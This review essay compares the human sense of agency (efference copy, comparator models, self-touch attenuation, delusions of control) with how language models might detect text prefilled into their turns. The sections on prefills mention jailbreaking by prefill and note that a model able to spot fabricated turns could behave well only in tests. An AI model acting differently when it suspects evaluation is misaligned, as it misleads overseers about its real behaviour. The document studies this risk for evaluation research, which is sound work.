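# The human sense of agency, comparator models and choice blindness as analogies for how language models detect text they did not write

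## Telling one's own acts and words from those of others

The sense of agency is the experience or judgement that one is the cause of an action and its effects. People hardly notice it in daily life, and psychologists have learned much of what they know about it by making it fail. In one experiment, a person picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly hands over the other photograph, and the person often explains why they preferred the one they were handed. Researchers can put a chat language model, a program that answers people by predicting text, in a position that looks similar. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's models to name the word that a sentence brought to mind, wrote an unrelated word into the model's reply, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

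In both set-ups, a person or model is credited with a choice that another party made, and can accept or disown it. How far the likeness goes is an open question, and it matters in practice because many safety tests of language models depend on a model continuing text it did not write.

### Ownership, agency and authorship

When a doctor lifts a patient's arm during an examination, the patient feels the arm rise and knows it is their own, but did not raise it. Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, uses this case and that of a person pushed from behind to distinguish ownership from agency. Ownership is the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience, such as the arm's movement. Agency is the sense of being the one who causes or generates an action. The two coincide when someone reaches for a cup, but brain damage can also separate them. Haggard (2026), in *Sense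 of Agency*, describes patients with anarchic hand syndrome, who make movements towards nearby objects after an injury to the middle of the frontal lobes and experience those movements as involuntary.

Gallagher applies the distinction between ownership and agency to thinking. Some people with schizophrenia report thoughts that someone else has put into their minds; one patient attributed thoughts like "Kill God" to "this chap, Chris". Gallagher holds that the patient still has ownership, since the thought occurs in the patient's own stream of consciousness, but lacks agency. *A role for ownership and authorship in the analysis of thought insertion* argues instead that such patients typically lack both. *Reconstructing the minimal self* (de Haan and de Bruin, 2010) goes further, arguing that Gallagher's own examples show ownership and agency influencing each other, blending and varying by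 degree. That objection weakens the case for treating them as two separate modules. It does much less to undermine the observation that the patient in the examination room would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

Speech brings in a complication that arm movements do not, because a person can deliberately say a sentence that someone else composed. The sociologist Erving Goffman split the ordinary idea of "the speaker" into parts. As the EMCA Wiki, a reference site, defines them, the animator is the person speaking, the author is the person who chose the words, and the principal is the person whose beliefs or sentiments the words express. A spokeswoman who reads out a minister's statement, drafted by an aide, is only the animator. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyzes an everyday example in which a woman telling a story repeats a remark her husband made, speaking his words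 in her own voice.

Gottfried Vosgerau and Martin Voss draw a similar distinction for thoughts in *Authorship and Control over Thoughts* (2014). They argue that any thought a person finds by introspection is, by definition, that person's own. But people do not see themselves as having authored all their thoughts, in ordinary life as well as in illness. (A jingle that comes to mind unbidden would be an example.) To explain why inserted thoughts seem so alien, Vosgerau and Voss also point to a lack of control.

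Authorship is the notion that matters most for a language model. A model has no body, and the nearest thing it has to ownership is a label in a transcript that assigns a stretch of text to the assistant. Text that someone else inserts carries the same label. Goffman's principal matters too, because someone else may write words in the assistant's name that defend the position the model would have taken. When asked whether such a passage is its own, a model might answer according to who wrote it or according to whether it agrees with it. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities unless their experiment varies authorship and agreement separately.

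### Feeling and judgement

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) distinguishes a feeling of agency, which is an automatic, non-conceptual registration of whether one is the agent, from a judgement of agency, which is a belief about who started the action. The feeling usually stays in the background while someone types or walks. The judgement draws on the feeling and on anything else that seems relevant, including general knowledge and the circumstances. A person who hears a glass break and sees that nobody else is in the room may conclude "I must have knocked it" without having had a feeling of agency.

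Haggard adds that both are separate from the facts of agency, meaning who actually did what. It only makes sense to speak of errors in relation to these facts. People sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports a case where the feeling of agency and the judgement of it seem to differ. In the second experiment, with 47 people after exclusions, a player pressed a key, a synthetic voice called out "left" or "right", and a game character then moved that way and won or lost points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others the player could only press the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The experimenters measured the feeling of agency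 through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it really was. Players showed this tendency for the interval between their key press and the voice but not for the interval between the voice and the character's movement, and it made no difference whether they had chosen the direction. Yet when asked directly how far they had caused the movement, players mostly said they had caused it if they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not if the computer had picked it.

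The explicit half of that result is easy to accept, but the implicit half relies on binding, a disputed measure. Synofzik and colleagues point to evidence that binding reflects causality in general and has no special tie to agency. In addition, the interval that players failed to shorten began with the computer's voice, which they had not produced themselves, so its normal length is weak evidence that they felt no agency over the final movement.

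### How a chat model reads and extends a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The dog wagged its", it might give "tail" a probability of 0.95 and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. A separate routine then samples, drawing one token at random according to those probabilities (or, in the strictest setting, always taking the most likely one). The program adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and repeats the process, building the answer one token at a time.

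The model receives a conversation as a single text, divided by special markers into labelled turns. The text usually starts with instructions called the system prompt, followed by alternating user messages and assistant replies. Developers train the model on dialogues so that, when the text ends with a marker opening the assistant's turn, the model continues with something an assistant would write. When the user sends a new message, the software supplies the whole transcript again with that message at the end. Nothing carries over inside the network between turns except through this text, so the model receives its own earlier replies as text, just as it receives the user's messages.

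For each token a language model reads, every layer of the network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers. The activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that position, and they include the model's prediction of what comes next. Later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones. Because activations do not change once computed, the software can cache some of them to avoid recomputing them. Caching does not change the result, apart from small rounding differences.

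The sampling routine sits outside the network and returns only the token it drew. If someone types the same token into the same place, with the same formatting around it, the network computes the same activations as it would have if the token had been sampled. Nothing in the transcript or the activations can therefore reveal an insertion that exactly matches what the model would have written. Other insertions may be detectable because they fit the model's earlier predictions poorly. Most tokens the model samples are ones it had rated as fairly likely, while a word like "bread" after a sentence that has nothing to do with food is one it had rated as very unlikely. Both the prediction and the word remain available to later positions, so the network could in principle compare them.

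### Prefills

A prefill is text that someone else has written and placed in the model's turn, as if the model had produced it. Many uses are mundane. Where the provider allows it, a programmer who wants an answer in a strict data format may begin the reply with an opening bracket and let the model continue. A novelist may supply the first line of a character's speech. Lindsey notes that prefills are also a common tactic for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. An answer that already starts with agreement is harder to turn into a refusal. Developers train their models to resist such prefills.

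Researchers also rely on prefills for several purposes, listed in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators write misconduct into a model's earlier turns to see whether it continues. Researchers in AI control, who look for safe ways to use untrusted models, edit or replace a model's outputs as it works. If a model can tell that its past turns are not its own, it may behave well in the test for that reason alone, and the developers will overestimate how well it would behave otherwise. Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to tell such text from its own output "prefill awareness".

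Their experiments show the main forms an insertion can take. They start from trivial choices on which a model gives the same answer across seven rewordings of the question, such as a steady preference for indie games over blockbusters. Then they tamper in one of three places:

- in the reasoning that some models write out before answering, where they insert a train of thought and break it off in mid-sentence;
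- in the answer itself, where they supply roughly the first 25 words and let the model finish;
- in the conversation's history, where they fabricate a complete earlier reply in favour of blockbusters and have the user ask for one final answer.

The triviality is deliberate, because a model that backs away from an inserted plan to take over the world may be refusing harmful content without recognizing that someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues also run versions in which the inserted text argues for the model's usual choice. The model then sees its usual opinion in words it did not write, which separates Goffman's author from his principal.

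They score two things. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly says that someone inserted the text. Resistance means that its continuation moves away from the position in the inserted text and back towards its usual answer, whether or not it says anything about the source. Detection is a judgement in the sense of Synofzik and colleagues, an explicit verdict open to any evidence. The prompt that *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives to Llama, a model from Meta, states a 50 per cent chance that researchers wrote the start of the reply, suggests looking for abrupt changes of style or an opening in someone else's voice, and requires a verdict. A careful human editor could follow the same instructions. Resistance is not the counterpart of a feeling, because it is behaviour, and a model may return to indie games because it favours them whenever the subject comes up. The counterpart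 would be a signal inside the network that registers foreign text without anyone asking, and to find that, researchers have to measure or alter the activations.

The term "false positive" refers to opposite mistakes in these two sources. Haggard uses it for a person feeling responsible for something they did not do, while Wang and colleagues use it for a model treating text it wrote as not its own.

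### What a good analogy has to show

Because researchers in both fields describe outputs as "own" or "foreign", a comparison between the fields could easily rest on little more than shared wording. The comparison is useful only if people and models face the same problem, have the same kind of information to solve it with, and succeed and fail in the same pattern.

People have to sort events by their source quickly and continuously while they act, whereas a model has to sort text that already appears under its own label. In most conversations the model did write the assistant's turns, so it is not obvious why training would have produced a way to detect text it didn't write. Lindsey offers two reasons. Tracking whether past tokens were likely helps a model predict the next ones, and spotting a prefill helps it resist jailbreaks. Both are plausible, but Lindsey presents them as speculation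 about mechanism.

The test is harder to pass on information. A person who moves an arm has information that no bystander has, because the command came from that person's own brain. But any reader can see a transcript, and anyone with an ear for style may notice a clumsy insertion. So it matters how a model arrives at a correct answer. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model works out afresh, from the raw text, what it would have said. At the other, it consults the prediction it had already computed before the inserted word arrived. The second is much closer to the process described in theories of human movement, though even the first draws on the model's own tendencies, which a stranger reading the transcript would have to guess.

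Correct answers alone can't show whether two systems work alike, and errors are usually better evidence. But a language model's errors are also hard to interpret. Lindsey points out that models' training data contain demonstrations of introspection, so a model can talk like an introspective agent whether or not it is one. A model that accepts an inserted choice and gives a fluent reason for it may be doing what the person with the wrong photograph does, or it may be reproducing the way people in its training text defend what they appear to have said. A single exchange is consistent with either explanation, so experimenters need to vary the conditions and see whether the same changes make people and models more or less likely to accept a choice they did not make.

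## How the nervous system marks sensations it has caused

When an image slides across the retina, either the eye or something in the world has moved, and the receptors respond alike in both cases. Similarly, a fingertip under a given pressure sends much the same signal whoever is pressing. Physiologists call input caused by an animal's own movement reafference, and input with an outside cause exafference. As Fukutomi and Carlson explain in *A History of Corollary Discharge* (2020), the sense organs can't separate the two. The central nervous system separates them using internal copies of the commands it sends to the muscles.

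Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, is associated with a simple demonstration. When a person looks from one side of a room to the other, the room appears to stay still. If they close one eye and gently push the other through the eyelid with a fingertip, the room appears to jump. The image moves across the retina both times, but only the first movement began with a command to the eye muscles. Haggard describes Helmholtz's explanation that the visual system uses this command to predict how the image will move, then subtracts that motion before the person becomes aware of it. A push from a finger comes without such a prediction, so the person sees the motion. Since the person also pushed the eye on purpose, the difference must depend on particular commands to particular muscles, not on who was responsible.

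### Why the fly and the fish circled

In 1950 two research groups independently published similar experiments on this problem. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, in Germany, started from a puzzle about a reflex in flies. When the whole scene moves past a fly, the fly turns with it, which keeps the image steady. But when a fly turns left of its own accord, the scene sweeps to the right, and the reflex should turn the fly back. Since flies can turn without trouble, either voluntary movement switches the reflex off or the nervous system allows for the motion that the turn will cause.

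To find out, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a blowfly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, so that every turn moved the image in the opposite direction from usual. If voluntary movement switched the reflex off, this fly should have moved normally. Instead, it circled continuously as soon as it started to move in either direction. The reflex was evidently still at work, so in an ordinary fly something must cancel its trigger. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that a copy of the outgoing command, which they called the efference copy, does the cancelling:

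external part = actual input − predicted self-caused input

Some invented figures show why the fly can't stop turning. Suppose a left turn normally sweeps the image right at 10 degrees per second, with rightward motion counted as positive. In an intact fly, subtracting this expected motion from the actual motion leaves an external part of 10 − 10 = 0, so the reflex does not respond. If the scene also drifts right at 3 degrees per second, the external part is 13 − 10 = 3, and the reflex corrects only for the drift. With the head upside down, the same left turn sweeps the image left, and the result is −10 − 10 = −20. The reflex responds as if the scene were moving rapidly left and turns the fly further left, which makes the image move even faster.

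For this kind of cancellation, the motor centre sends a command to the muscles and a copy towards the sensory centre. Because the copy concerns muscles, a process called a forward model has to turn it into a prediction of what the senses will pick up. When the movement produces its sensory input, the sensory centre subtracts the prediction and passes on the difference. In the rotated fly, the forward model still predicts the input for a head that is the right way up.

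Roger Sperry, an American neuropsychologist, inverted one eye of a swellfish and covered the other with a foil blinder. His fish circled too. To find out where the effect arose, he removed the fish's balance organs and parts of its brain. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual area of the midbrain) that received input from the inverted eye. Sperry called the signal he inferred a corollary discharge, meaning one that follows directly from the motor command. Many researchers now use his term and "efference copy" interchangeably. Fukutomi and Carlson reserve "efference copy" for a signal used for subtraction and use "corollary discharge" for any motor-related signal that influences sensory processing, whether it dampens, boosts or otherwise changes the response.

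### A gate in the cricket and a negative image in the fish

Animals' circling is indirect evidence for an internal copy, because movement also produces feedback from muscles, joints and balance organs. Some visual neurons in crayfish, for example, stop responding to moving objects while the eye moves, but they also stop when an experimenter moves the eye and there is no command to copy. To rule out feedback, physiologists prevent the movement and record the command on its way to the muscles. If sensory neurons still change their activity in time with the command, the cause must be internal.

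James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig studied how crickets hear while singing. A male cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together, which produces over 100 decibels close to the wings, and his ears are on his front legs. Poulet and Hedwig found that his auditory neurons respond to his own song with fewer impulses than to equally loud sounds when he is resting. When they removed one wing, which made the song silent, inhibition still reached these neurons in step with the wing movements. They then cut the motor and sensory nerves, apart from the auditory ones. The cricket could no longer sing, but the inhibition continued in time with the motor commands for the song. In 2006 they identified the neuron responsible. Activating it suppressed the auditory neurons, and inactivating it during song removed the inhibition. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive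 cercal giant interneurons*, found similar inhibition in neurons that respond to wind and trigger escape, so the draught from a cricket's own wings doesn't make him flee.

The cricket experiments are physiological proof of a corollary discharge, but not of the subtraction of a predicted sound from what the cricket hears. The neuron's signal is timed to the song and partly suppresses the cricket's response to sound, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it carries a prediction of what the song will sound like.

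Subtraction has better support in African mormyrid fish, which emit brief electric pulses. These fish also sense the much weaker electric fields of their prey, but each pulse disturbs the receptors that detect those fields for about a tenth of a second. A gate that stayed closed that long would hide the prey as well. Curtis Bell paralysed a fish with curare, which silenced its electric organ but left the command for each pulse intact and easy to record. He then delivered an artificial pulse with every command. Neurons in the first electrosensory area of the brain responded strongly at first, but hardly at all after several minutes of pairing. When Bell stopped the artificial pulse, the same neurons began to respond to the command alone, with roughly the inverse of their original response. This new response faded as the commands continued without a pulse.

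Physiologists call this inverted pattern a negative image. Adding it to the expected input brings the total close to zero and leaves anything unexpected unchanged. Bell's fish also formed a new negative image within minutes, for a stimulus that the laboratory's equipment produced.

In the same fish, the command for a pulse also blocks the response to the fish's own pulse in the pathway for signals from other fish. But it boosts the response for a few milliseconds in the pathway that detects nearby objects by how they distort the fish's own field, because the self-caused input is useful there. The nervous system can therefore mark a sensation as self-caused without weakening it. The negative image is a more useful comparison for language models, because a signal that indicates only that a system is producing speech would not reveal a substituted word.

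### Tickling and pressing

People can't easily tickle themselves, which gave psychologists a way to look for cancellation in humans. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1998), in *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation*, scanned people's brains while a device moved a stimulus back and forth on their left palm twice a second. Either the person moved the device with their right hand or the experimenter moved it. When people produced the touch themselves, they found it less ticklish, and their secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch, was less active.

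*Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) describes an experiment in which people moved a robot's arm with their left hand while a second robot reproduced the movement on their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, intense and pleasant than the same touch from a robot acting alone. The touch became more ticklish as the experimenters lengthened the delay between movement and touch, or rotated the direction of the touch further from that of the hand. A growing mismatch between the predicted and actual touch explains this gradient. Distraction by the moving hand doesn't, because people were still moving and still causing the touch at every delay and rotation.

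The prediction can also change with experience. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, reported that people quickly learn to expect a delay between their movement and the touch, and quickly lose that expectation. This is reminiscent of Bell's fish.

Ratings of ticklishness are rather loose measurements. Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues introduced a stricter test in 2003, the force-matching task, in which people reproduce a force instead of describing it. In the version that *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* used with thirty volunteers, a motorized lever presses on the right index finger. The person then recreates that force in one of two ways, by pressing on the lever with the left index finger or by moving a slider that controls the motor, at half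 a newton per centimetre. If the brain weakens touch that it predicts, people who press directly should press too hard, because their own press feels lighter than it is. They should do better with the slider, since pushing a slider sideways does not normally squeeze a finger. (Researchers have also used the task in schizophrenia, to ask whether faulty prediction helps to explain why some patients experience their own actions as someone else's.)

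The slider is a useful comparison because the person using it also acts on purpose and causes the force. In *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas*, Kilteni and Ehrsson (2020) added an intermediate condition, in which people pressed a sensor 25 centimetres to the side of the left finger. The forces people produced differed reliably between this arrangement, pressing a sensor directly above the finger, and using the slider.

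The formula needs adjusting because, taken literally, it implies that people should feel nothing when they press on their own finger exactly as predicted, whereas they feel a weaker press. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability in self-touch*, a 2025 analysis of force matching, argues that the brain divides the sensation by an amount that depends on the prediction, and that the prediction itself is noisy. If so, people's presses should vary more from trial to trial when they press directly, because errors in the prediction add to errors in the sensation. The measurement is also noisy. *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task* (McNaughton, Hope and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 138 people, partly to work out how many repetitions a stable estimate needs.

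The brain seems to weaken a self-made touch because it predicts the touch, rather than because it classifies the touch as self-made afterwards. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, tested this with trials in which one finger moved to tap the other and unexpectedly failed to make contact. The touch on the passive finger still felt weaker, so expecting contact was enough. This is hard to explain if the brain weakens the touch only after it has evidence of contact.

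### Does prediction dampen touch or sharpen it?

Outside research on movement, many psychologists hold nearly the opposite view, that expectation boosts the signals it predicts. Press, Kok and Yon (2019) describe the conflict in *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox*. Perception should be accurate, and because sensory signals are noisy, it helps to boost the expected ones. Perception should also be informative, which favours suppressing what one already knew. Both goals are reasonable, but theories built on them make incompatible claims about whether an expected event should be more or less prominent. It isn't obvious why expected signals should be boosted in general but not when the body's own movements cause them.

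Thomas, Yon and colleagues (2021) object in *Action enhances predicted touch* that the classic studies compared moving with resting, or immediate touch with delayed touch, and never varied how probable the touch was. They ran three experiments with thirty people each. In the first, people held the right index finger above the left one, lowered it, and felt a tap on the left. When the moving finger hit a button, the tap felt weaker than when they were told to keep still. When the finger touched nothing and a motion tracker triggered the tap, the tap felt stronger than when they were told to keep still. They suspect that the usual weakening comes from the extra touch on the moving finger, which movement dampens anyway.

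Their other two experiments varied probability directly. People learned that one movement always produced a tap on the left index finger and another always produced a tap on the middle finger. In the test, the tap came to the expected finger only two-thirds of the time. In both experiments, taps on the expected finger felt slightly stronger (p = 0.041 and p = 0.016).

These differences are small and may partly reflect how people answer. Thomas and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. In this model, a shift in the starting point represents a bias towards answering "stronger", and a change in the rate at which evidence builds up represents a change in perception. Letting expectation affect the starting point improved the fit far more than letting it affect the rate. The effect on the rate did explain some further variation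 between people, so a perceptual component remains plausible.

Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, challenged the first experiment's comparison condition. Being told to hold back a movement may itself weaken touch, which would make touch in any other condition seem enhanced by comparison. They ran three preregistered experiments, again with thirty people each, and added a baseline condition in which people relaxed and received a two-newton tap. Moving without making contact did not change how strong the tap felt relative to this baseline. Taps after a "don't move" signal felt weaker than the baseline, and comparing movement trials with those trials reproduced the apparent enhancement.

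In their third experiment, the moving finger usually hit a sensor, but in a fifth of trials a motor had silently withdrawn the sensor. The tap on the opposite hand still felt weaker than at rest, by roughly 0.07 to 0.20 newtons, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 when the finger made contact. Simultaneous touch on both hands therefore can't be the whole cause of the weakening. General dampening during movement can't be either. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022) found in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* that movement makes people less precise about any touch, while only self-produced touch also feels weaker, and that the two effects are uncorrelated.

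Job and Kilteni make the stronger case about self-touch, and later work from the same laboratory supports them. In *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*, Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024) found that taps on one finger felt progressively weaker as the other hand approached, and weakest at the moment of self-touch. Similar movements had no such effect when people did not expect self-touch. In *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 24 people and found signs of the prediction before the touch arrived.

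The criticism of the "don't move" trials doesn't apply to the experiments in which Thomas and colleagues varied probability, because people moved on every trial. In their published reply to reviewers, Job and Kilteni argue that those taps were more like touch from outside than self-touch, because the link between movement and tap was arbitrary. That is a fair point, but it limits their own claim that prediction weakens touch to movements that would naturally produce that touch. Other learned links between actions and effects may work differently. The experiments of Thomas and colleagues also lacked a condition at rest, so they can't show whether the expected taps became stronger or the unexpected ones weaker.

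Studies of vision and sound have not settled how the brain treats sensations it has caused. Yon and colleagues (2018), in *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes*, could more easily identify what people were seeing from their brain activity when the image matched their movement. *The effects of action-based predictions in early visual cortex* (2026) reports no such advantage for self-caused images over external ones, though its participants could predict both kinds. A virtual-reality study, *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* (2025), found weakening for self-caused sounds but not for touch. *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* (2025) raises a more basic challenge. As its title indicates, it proposes that judgements drift towards an average, which could look like an effect of prediction.

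A prediction-based theory of agency does not depend on whether the brain cancels expected touch. In *Cancelling cancellation?*, Press, Thomas and Yon (2023) doubt that it does, but argue that most explanations of motor control and felt agency can hold without cancellation. The brain could compare predicted and actual sensations to work out who acted, even if the predicted sensations felt no weaker.

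## The comparator model of the human sense of agency

If the brain can predict the touch that a movement will cause, it could use that prediction to work out who made the movement. The British psychologist Christopher Frith built a theory of agency on this idea to explain why some people with schizophrenia insist that someone else is moving their hands or thinking their thoughts. In his 1992 book *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of Schizophrenia*, he traced such complaints to a fault in how people keep track of what they intend to do. *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action* (Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert, 2000) tied the theory to an existing account of how the brain controls the limbs. Psychologists call the result the comparator model.

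### One reach, three comparisons

A movement starts from a goal, or desired state, such as a hand closed around a cup. A controller, or inverse model, works out which motor commands would produce that state. The commands go to the muscles, and a copy goes to a forward model, which predicts where the hand will be and what the person will feel. Feedback from the skin, muscles and eyes arrives later. Because the brain can't observe the hand's position directly, it estimates the actual state from this feedback, its predictions and the commands it has issued.

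The brain can then make three comparisons:

- Desired with predicted. This happens before any feedback arrives, so the brain can correct a command that is about to miss.
- Desired with actual. The difference is the distance the hand still has to go.
- Predicted with actual. This happens once feedback comes in. The difference helps to improve later predictions and to separate self-caused sensations from external ones.

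Frith and his colleagues attribute the sense of agency to a comparison between predicted and actual feedback. Carruthers (2010) gives a strict version of this claim in *The case for the comparator model*, in which people have a sense of agency if and only if the predicted and actual feedback are identical.

Suppose someone reaches for a cup. The controller issues a command, and the forward model predicts that the hand will end up to the left of the handle. Because this differs from the desired position, the brain adjusts the command while the arm is still moving, and the new prediction puts the hand on the handle. Sensory feedback then matches this prediction, and the person has a sense of having picked up the cup. In *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) write that people lifting a cup know that they want to lift it without letting it slip, but are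 probably unaware of their adjustments to speed, grip width and grip force.

The choice of comparison matters when a reach does not go to plan:

| What happens | Desired and actual | Predicted and actual | Sense of agency, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person picks up their own cup | match | match | yes |
| The person absent-mindedly picks up a neighbour's cup | mismatch | match | yes |
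| Someone jogs the person's elbow | mismatch | mismatch | not for the jolt |
| Someone pushes the person's resting hand onto the handle just as they want it there | match | no prediction to match | no |

### Watching a hand that may not be one's own

To test the model, experimenters have to break the link between a movement and what the person sees of it. Torsten Nielsen did this in 1963 with a mirror. People drew a straight line while watching what they took to be their own hand, but on some trials the mirror showed the experimenter's hand in the same place. When that hand veered off the line, people moved their own hand the opposite way to bring it back to the line.

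Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod used a computer for a similar purpose in 1998. People tried to draw a straight line on a screen with a hand they could not see, and on some trials the computer tilted the line. Carruthers reports that when the tilt was 5 or 10 degrees, people steered the other way to keep the line straight but could not report that anything was wrong.

Chloé Farrer and colleagues tested how large the angle of distortion must be for people to notice it. In one of their studies, people did better than chance at spotting a distortion of 15 degrees or more. At 10 degrees or less they did worse than chance, mostly taking the distorted movement for an accurate picture of their own. In another study, people accepted a distortion of 25 degrees as accurate on 21.9 per cent of trials.

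People can also fail to notice delays. Blakemore and colleagues report that none of the participants in the tickling experiment with two robots noticed the delays, which lasted up to 300 milliseconds.

In 2001 Nicolas Franck and colleagues tested distortions of angle and timing in *Defective recognition of one's own actions in schizophrenic patients*. Participants moved a joystick under a mirror, in which they saw a computer-drawn hand just above their real one. The drawn hand copied the movement exactly, departed from it by 5 to 40 degrees, or lagged behind it by 50 to 500 milliseconds. The study compared 29 healthy people with 24 patients with schizophrenia, six of whom had delusions of influence, the belief that an outside force controlled their actions. Patients with and without these delusions made more errors than healthy people when the hand lagged. When it moved at an angle, the patients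 with delusions made more errors than both other groups.

The six patients were a small sample and were on average about twelve years younger than the other patients. The experimenters asked whether the movement on the screen corresponded exactly to the person's own, so someone could answer "no" and still feel that they were moving the hand.

Daprati, Franck and colleagues (1997), in *Looking for the agent*, asked people whether the hand they saw on a screen was theirs. Participants moved a hand out of sight while the screen showed either their own hand, an experimenter's hand making the same movement, or an experimenter's hand making a different one. Nearly all the errors came when the experimenter made the same movement. Healthy people made the fewest errors, and patients with delusions of control or verbal hallucinations made the most.

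### Why delusions of control point to prediction

One patient with schizophrenia said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Blakemore and colleagues point out that in most such cases the movement matches what the patient intended. Comparing the desired state with the actual state would therefore show no error, which is a reason to look for the fault in the prediction. They suggest that the patient knows the goal and that the hand has moved, but is not aware of the predicted movement. People normally feel that they have started a movement slightly before it happens, so that feeling presumably depends on the prediction. A second fault, in the patient's beliefs, turns this odd experience into a conviction that an outside force is responsible. Frith (2000), in *Explaining the symptoms of schizophrenia*, also blames a failure to derive predicted consequences from a forward model.

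Several experiments fit this account. In 1989 Frith and John Done had people fire at targets in a game that kept changing which way the joystick fired, so that players made mistakes. In one condition the game hid the bullet for the first two seconds of its flight. Patients with delusions of control made no more mistakes than other people, but they corrected fewer of them while the bullet was hidden. To correct a mistake without seeing the bullet, players had to know which way they had moved their hand, and these patients apparently knew this less well.

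In a tickling study from 2000, people rated the feel of a piece of foam moved across their palm, either by themselves or by an experimenter. Healthy people found their own touch less intense and less ticklish than the experimenter's, as did patients without delusions of control or auditory hallucinations. Patients with either symptom rated the two touches alike.

Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues followed this up in 2005 with the force-matching task. Patients with schizophrenia matched the target force more accurately than healthy people, exceeding it by less. This is unusually good evidence, because inattention, medication and general ill health would normally make people worse at a task. But as Carruthers notes, the study did not analyse how the effect related to particular symptoms. Other studies group delusions of control with hearing voices and inserted thoughts, so they show that prediction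 is weaker in some patients, but not that weak prediction removes the sense of agency over movement in particular.

The hand experiments raise a harder problem. In the study by Daprati and colleagues, patients claimed the experimenter's hand as theirs, although people who believe that others control their movements might be expected to disown their own hand. People with damage to the parietal lobe, a region that helps the brain keep track of the body, make the same mistake without having delusions of control.

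Carruthers answers that one fault could cause both the delusion and the errors. To tell their own hand from someone else's, people have to compare the hand they see with their non-visual sense of how they moved, which depends partly on prediction. Patients with poor predictions have less to compare the hand with, so they too often accept someone else's as their own. He proposes a different cause for patients with parietal damage, the loss of access to feedback from the limb itself. Some of these patients performed a gesture clumsily, saw the experimenter perform it well, and concluded that they had improved.

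This is ingenious, but it implies that patients with parietal damage should lose their sense of agency whenever they can't see what they are doing. Carruthers concedes that nobody has reported this.

A more basic doubt is that people without working forward models should be very clumsy, and patients with delusions of control are not. Blakemore and colleagues could reply that the patients still use the predictions automatically but are not aware of them. That would explain why the patients are not clumsy, but it fits poorly with the tickling and force-matching results, because the weakening of self-touch is also automatic. Predictions that are imprecise rather than absent would fit better. Synofzik and colleagues suggest something like this, and argue that the patients rely more on what they can see afterwards.

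### Slips and silent corrections

A typist who hits the wrong key doesn't suspect that someone else pressed it, as she would if the sense of agency depended on getting what she wanted. The comparator model explains why. The forward model predicts the feedback from a copy of the command that moved the finger, so the feedback matches the prediction even though the key was wrong.

The same reply has trouble explaining anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand grasps objects against their wishes. The patient's own brain commands these movements too, so a copy of each command should presumably reach the forward model, and the prediction should match the feedback. The patient should then feel like the agent, but does not. Blakemore and colleagues explain the complaint by saying that the patient knows that what the hand is doing conflicts with what they intended. But this explanation relies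 on comparing the desired state with the actual state, and slips seemed to rule out that comparison as the basis of agency. A defender of the comparator model could suppose that the hand's commands bypass the forward model, but that would need separate evidence.

Blakemore and colleagues contrast these patients with others who show utilization behaviour after damage to the frontal lobes. They pick up and use whatever is in front of them, even when this is inappropriate, and feel that they meant to. When an examiner asks why, they may say they thought the examiner wanted them to. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that they had formed no intention beforehand, so the action had nothing to conflict with.

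Small corrections also pose a difficulty for the model, because people can make them without losing their sense of agency. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants saw a line that did not match their hand movement, and their brains registered the mismatch well enough to correct for it. They still felt that they were drawing the line. Critics of the model concluded that a sense of agency does not require actual feedback from the movement. Carruthers replies that the model never required people to be aware of the feedback. The brain must have represented and used it, or participants could not have kept the line straight.

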